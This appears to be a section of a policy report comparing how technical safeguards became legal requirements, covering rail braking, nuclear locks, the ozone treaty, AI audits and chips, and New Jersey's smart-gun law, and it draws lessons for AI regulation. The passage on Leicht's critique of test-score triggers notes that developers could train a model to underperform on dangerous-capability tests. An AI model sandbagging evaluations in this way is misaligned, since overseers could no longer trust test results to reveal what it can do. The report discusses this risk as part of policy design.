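An AI treaty would have to overcome rivalry between governments and unfinished technology at the same time. In most of the other cases, one obstacle mattered most at any given moment, though another often replaced it later.

| Case | State of the technology | Main obstacle | What changed | Years from workable safeguard to requirement |
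|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train braking | Good on a few lines by 2001, no national system in 2008 | Cost, then engineering and staff | Fatal crashes at Graniteville and Chatsworth | 7 |
| Nuclear locks | Prototype in 1961 | Armed services' fear of being locked out | Concern about foreign custody, later a plan to cut crews | 1 in Europe, 16 for Minuteman, 30 for submarines |
| Ozone treaty | Main substitutes unfinished in 1987 | No reason to invest while CFCs were legal | The ozone hole and DuPont's reversal | None, as the treaty came first |
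| Chip location | Basic version by May 2025 | Industry and White House priorities | Smuggling scandal | 1½ so far |
| Government testing | Can reveal dangerous abilities, cannot prove safety | Missing science for safety, missing legal access for abilities | The EU gained power to demand access | Under 2 in the EU, no requirement in Britain or the US |
| US outside audits | Auditors can check a company against its own plan | White House, House leaders and disputes over state laws | Democrats won both chambers | Nearly 3 since California's first bill, no federal requirement |
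| EU AI Act | Most standards unfinished | Late standards and missing authorities | Legislators postponed duties by up to 16 months | None, as the law came first |
| AI treaty | Chip counts nearly ready, other methods years away | Rivalry and weak verification | Companies proposed voluntary limits | No agreement |

The waiting times depend on what counts as workable. The wait for train braking was seven years if counted from Amtrak's modern system in 2001, but 37 years if counted from 1971, when accident investigators asked for simpler speed control.

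### Explanations that recur

Opposition from companies that would have to pay is the explanation for delay that fits the most cases. CFC producers resisted limits until 1986, AI developers fought California's first bill, and Nvidia's trade association opposed location checks. But after regulation had begun to look likely, DuPont came to support limits on CFCs, OpenAI came to support outside assessment, and Nvidia imposed tracking on some of its own customers. Company opposition cannot explain the delays over nuclear locks, which no private industry had to pay for.

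Weak state capacity also recurs, but mostly after a law has passed. The American railway regulator had too few specialists to review safety plans, and several European countries had not named their AI authorities. In the eight cases, a lack of staff was never the main reason a legislature refused to act.

Some explanations fit only one case well. A careful judgement that the safeguard cost more than it would save fits train braking. Rivalry between states is the main obstacle only for the AI treaty, although the speaker of the House also used it as an argument against domestic limits. Only the nuclear locks raised the fear that a safeguard would fail in the emergency it was built for.

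Unfinished technology held back several safeguards, but it was not always unfinished for the same reason. Nobody knows how to certify that an AI model is safe, however much a company might gain from doing so. CFC substitutes were unfinished largely because companies had no reason to finish them.

### What the sample leaves out

All eight cases are safeguards that people argued about for years. They exclude safeguards that governments adopted promptly and those that engineers tried and abandoned, which makes politics look more important than it is. Suppose engineers propose 100 safeguards. Fifty never work, governments adopt 30 within two years, and 20 work but are delayed. If politics is the main obstacle for 15 of those 20, it accounts for 75 percent of the cases in a study of delayed safeguards, but only 15 percent of all proposals.

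The three older safeguards also all eventually became requirements, so studying them explains little about why some safeguards never do. Hindsight also affects which disasters people choose as examples. People remember Chatsworth because a law followed. The Silver Spring collision of 1996 led to congressional hearings but no mandate.

### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists have studied why some disasters change policy and others do not. Much of this work builds on a 1984 book by John Kingdon, who interviewed people involved in American health and transport policy. As Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, summarises it, Kingdon described three "streams" that run mostly independently of one another:

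- **Problems:** events and public complaints that persuade officials something is wrong.
- **Policies:** proposals that experts develop and test against each other.
- **Politics:** elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups.

A policy window is a short period when the politics are favourable and someone can match a ready proposal to a recognised problem. After Chatsworth, Congress had a disaster, a bill that had already passed both houses in some form, and equipment that the largest railways had chosen. After Silver Spring it had only the disaster, since the railways had no common technical standard and their regulator opposed a mandate.

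Thomas Birkland's *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, rare and harmful, affects a particular community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same moment. He says "potential" because nobody can tell how much an event mattered until its effects appear, and his own research looked for them over the following two years. By that measure, it would be too early to dismiss the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face before July 2028.

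Birkland stresses that no event guarantees a change in policy. An event can break a deadlock or, as Chatsworth did, speed up a change already under way. His earlier research, which Signé also describes, found that the effect depends on whether the causes and harms are clear and whether organised groups are ready to use the event to push for change.

People can disagree about what an event means even when the facts are clear. Those who want a new law present the disaster as a policy failure that their proposal would have prevented. Their opponents try to slow the discussion until people are less alarmed and start asking about cost. Both sides can use the break-in at Hugging Face. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act can cite it as proof that companies need outside checks, while opponents can cite California's lawsuit as proof that existing law already applies.

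Attention alone is also not enough because a proposal can still be blocked. Herweg and colleagues (2015), whose work Signé reviews, distinguish an agenda window, in which a problem produces a proposal, from a decision window, in which the proposal has to get past everyone who can block it. In September 2026 frontier AI was on Congress's agenda, but the House leadership and the White House kept the decision window closed.

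Kingdon's framework and the idea of political will share a weakness. If analysts identify a policy window only after a law has passed, no case can count against the theory. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) responded with signs that analysts can check beforehand, including whether anyone has shown that the proposal is technically feasible, whether its cost is acceptable, and how much organised opposition it faces. By those signs, location checks for chips had better prospects in late 2026 than compulsory audits, because the technology was on sale and Nvidia's chief executive had told senators that smuggling was real.

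### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues compared three crises to find out what helps governments respond well.

In the financial crisis of 2007–08, assets lost more than $2 trillion in value and banks failed in many countries at once. Central banks and finance ministries already had emergency powers and understood how the panic was spreading. Governments later agreed on stricter rules for how much capital banks must hold and created the Financial Stability Board to watch for new dangers.

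The second crisis was WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day, and it cost Britain's health service £92 million. Microsoft had released a free fix that March, and no lobby opposed it, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre had the expertise to help coordinate the response, and the government then centralised its handling of cyber emergencies. International rules hardly changed, because no institution had the authority or a plan to change them.

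COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts, yet it did not lead to a strong international system for handling the next pandemic. The World Health Organization could not enforce its advice, governments competed for vaccines, and disputes about the origin of the virus made cooperation harder.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when the problem is undeniable, all the major powers suffer, people already trust the relevant experts, and institutions for coordination exist. The Hugging Face break-in met these conditions poorly because the harm fell mainly on one company and no international body was responsible for dealing with it.

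Three cases chosen for their variety cannot show how much each condition matters, and Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that people still dispute how well the financial response worked. Their practical advice does not depend on getting the conditions exactly right. They recommend that governments:

- draft agreements in advance, with a fixed core and sections that negotiators can adapt to the crisis;
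- give AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, with the money to perform it;
- work with developers on procedures for shutting down a model;
- set up emergency contacts between governments, including rivals;
- rehearse their decisions in exercises.

The first recommendation has a precedent in the ozone treaty. American officials drafted an amendment to limit HFCs years before other governments were ready to accept one, and the existing text helped governments agree quickly in 2016.

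### Laws written in a hurry

Relying on crises is risky because frightened legislators may write bad laws. They may adopt whichever proposal is already available, regulate too broadly because nobody wants to be blamed for a gap, or focus on preventing a repeat of the last accident and neglect other risks. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that rules made after a crisis nobody prepared for may be badly designed. They add that poorer countries had little influence over the financial rules written after 2008, although the crisis had hurt them too.

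The train-braking mandate partly supports this objection. It became law 34 days after the Chatsworth crash, with a deadline that most of the largest freight railways did not expect to meet and estimated costs far above its safety benefits. But both houses had voted for a mandate before the crash, so haste does not fully explain these problems.

A commission can put some time between a shock and a law. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a bipartisan commission that would make its first report within six months. In the meantime, Congress would immediately require independent reviewers and government safety reviews. The proposal is modelled on the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2002 the Markle Foundation, which Baird then ran, convened a task force that took six months to design a new system for sharing intelligence. Agencies began using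 its recommendations, the official 9/11 Commission adopted them, and they later became law.

Baird has a personal stake in that precedent, and commissions can give politicians an excuse for doing nothing. Asking for emergency measures at the same time reduces that risk, but Congress has so far refused to pass such measures.

### New Jersey's smart-gun law

A smart gun fires only for an authorised user, whom it might recognise by a fingerprint or by a radio chip in a ring or watch. Such guns could prevent some accidental shootings by children, some suicides and some crimes with stolen weapons. New Jersey passed a law in 2002 to encourage manufacturers to develop them. New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 130* set out the following steps:

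1. Every six months, the attorney general would report on whether smart guns were available. It was enough for one manufacturer to have delivered one production model to a dealer in any state.
2. About two years after a positive report, the state police would start compiling a list of approved models, which they had six months to finish.
3. About six months after that, dealers in New Jersey could sell no other new handguns, with exceptions for the police, the military and some shooting competitions.

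Under the law, the sale of a smart handgun anywhere in the country would have triggered a ban on ordinary handguns in New Jersey. The process had no fixed starting date and would have taken about three years, although press reports usually say 30 months.

In 2014 a shop in Maryland and another in California announced plans to stock the iP1, a German pistol that worked only near a special watch. Both were flooded with angry calls and messages from people who saw the New Jersey law as an attack on gun rights, and the Maryland shop's co-owner reported death threats. Both shops dropped their plans, according to MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* (2014). The law's sponsor, Loretta Weinberg, conceded that it had become an obstacle to the guns it was meant to promote. She offered to repeal it if the National Rifle Association promised not to obstruct the technology,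 but got no reply.

The shops' decision made commercial sense even without the threats. Suppose a hypothetical shop earns $200,000 a year in profit and expects smart guns to add $10,000. If a boycott cuts its existing profit by a tenth, stocking the guns leaves it $10,000 worse off. A manufacturer might have gained a protected market in New Jersey, but that would not have benefited a shop in Maryland.

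The ban never took effect. Giffords, a group that campaigns against gun violence, notes that New Jersey never found a gun on sale that met the law's definition. In 2019 the New Jersey Legislature replaced the law with *NJ S101*, under which a commission approves smart guns. Once it has approved the first, every gun shop must offer at least one alongside its ordinary stock.

The new law is much milder, but a manufacturer that applies for approval can still impose a duty on the shops it depends on. Biofire, which makes a pistol that recognises its owner's face and fingerprint, told The Trace (2023) that it would not apply because it wanted good relations with gun shops. The commission was also slow, and did not begin meeting until 2022 or publish its standards until 2023.

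It is harder to say how much the 2002 law delayed the technology. The Maryland Handgun Roster Board's *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2026) counts three smart guns on sale in the United States and notes that activity picked up around the time New Jersey dropped its original mandate. But sensors also improved in those years, and the early products were poor. The Trace reports that magnets could defeat the iP1's lock. The Maryland board still considers no smart gun broadly reliable and knows of no major manufacturer planning to make one. The law probably discouraged sellers, but a better law alone would not have produced a dependable gun.

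### Fitting the rule to the obstacle

When a company says that a safeguard is infeasible, legislators need advice from people who understand the technology and do not profit from the answer. The best example is the ozone treaty's expert panels, which at first kept out the companies that made CFCs. A similar body could have settled much of the argument over chip location checks by asking how accurate they had to be, on which chips and by when. The main risks are that companies control the information and send weak experts, or that the body causes new delays, as in New Jersey. A deadline for its findings would help limit those delays.

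When engineers understand the principle but have not finished the product, a technology-forcing rule with staged deadlines can give companies a reason to finish it. The ozone treaty did this by tightening its limits in steps and exempting essential uses that would have delayed the rest of the phase-out. Congress instead set a single deadline for the railways and later had to postpone it.

The main risk is that nobody yet knows what kind of solution would work. A law that demanded proof of a model's safety by 2028 would either stop all releases or reward companies for convincing paperwork. The starting date also has to be out of the companies' control. The New Jersey law did not meet this condition, and neither did the European Commission's first proposal for postponing the AI Act, which would have let companies put off their own duties by delaying technical standards.

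A government should also fund and staff an agency before the duties it enforces begin. The railway regulator had ten specialists to review 37 safety plans. At the pace the regulator expected, this would have taken two to three years if each specialist handled one plan at a time. Better-designed rules can reduce the number of people needed. In The Regulatory Review, Ido Sivan-Sevilla suggests replacing vague legal terms with indicators of compliance that a computer can check. This would work better for rules about record-keeping than for rules about whether a model is dangerous. If the duties don't begin until the agency is ready, however, opponents can block the law by withholding the agency's budget. Legislators can reduce that risk by passing the funding and a fixed starting date together.

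Disclosure and access rules suit areas where tests are weak. Anthropic, for example, found cyber incidents in its own records. Koonin opposes approval before release but would still require American developers to record their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents and show these records in confidence to a government body. The main risk, which he acknowledges, is that companies will fill in forms without becoming any safer. Government access can also do harm, as in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute's own tests led to attacks on real people.

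Finally, a law can give officials powers that begin only when something specific happens. For example, since the financial crisis, regulators have scored the largest international banks on how much damage their failure would do, and a bank above a set score automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. In AI, a test that reveals a dangerous ability could similarly trigger extra safeguards. Wilkinson and colleagues want emergency powers to start automatically too, with limits that courts can enforce.

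In *A Moving Target*, Leicht argues that such triggers work less well in practice than in theory. If the trigger is the opinion of an expert panel, companies cannot predict when the rule will apply. If it is a test score, developers can train a model to do badly on the test. Hiding an ability this way does not make the model less dangerous, whereas a bank that shrinks to stay below its threshold does reduce its risk. Leicht also sees a political problem, because legislators get little credit for a law that has no immediate effect.

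These objections are strongest for triggers based on test results. A trigger based on incidents is harder to manipulate, provided companies have to report them, but it takes effect only after harm or a near miss. Computing power is easy to measure, but a threshold based on it goes out of date. A law could use several triggers, so that a company would have to avoid all of them at once.

### A smaller programme, or a later one

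Koonin's proposals would do less than most of the bills before Congress. Besides disclosure and narrow international agreements, he wants the government to protect infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks, secure the files that contain finished models, and pay for research into how models work internally. He thinks companies underinvest in that research because everyone would benefit from the findings. The research would address the largest technical obstacle in AI regulation, and supporters of stricter laws seem to have little reason to object to it.

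He also sees merit in supervising AI developers as examiners supervise banks, which makes his programme less hands-off than it first appears. Examiners would be in continuous contact with developers and could require fixes before a problem became a public crisis. He is unsure whether developers would stay under such supervision, because a bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, while an AI company could move abroad or publish its model. That is a real risk with small developers, but a frontier developer would still need tens of thousands of advanced chips, whose export the United States controls, and would probably still want American customers.

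The deeper disagreement is over American leadership, which Koonin treats as a goal in itself. He argues that rules that slow only Western developers would let less accountable governments take the lead in AI. This is a good argument against a long, one-sided halt, but a much weaker one against audits, record-keeping or a short review before release, unless these delay American companies by more than their lead over foreign competitors.

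The day after the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws, Leicht raised a different doubt. Leicht opposed the ban but argued that nobody yet knew enough to write comprehensive rules. The EU first planned to regulate uses of AI, then added rules for general-purpose models, with thresholds based largely on how much computing went into training them. Developers then found that models improved when they did more computing while answering, which those thresholds do not count. Legislators also cannot simply wait and watch, because chip purchases do not reveal what the next kind of model will be, and effects on jobs or safety may appear too late to prevent harm.

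Later events only partly support this view. Leicht expected agents that work alone for long periods after extensive training by trial and reward. Broadly, these are the systems that caused the incidents of 2026, so the technology to be regulated has changed less than it might have. The FRONTIER Act also avoids some of the problem by basing its stricter duties on a company's revenue and spending as well as on the computing used for training. But it lets the Commerce Department raise the computing threshold and not lower it, which is the kind of fixed technical guess Leicht warns about.

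Leicht still recommends some action in the meantime. Transparency rules would work for almost any kind of model and would help officials see which kind they are dealing with. But they make a weak political platform, because a politician would find it hard to lead a campaign that calls AI the greatest danger in history and then asks only for transparency rules. Leicht also thinks that a good proposal can sometimes create its own policy window. If so, advocates who wait for a crisis before working out the details may be making such a window less likely to open.
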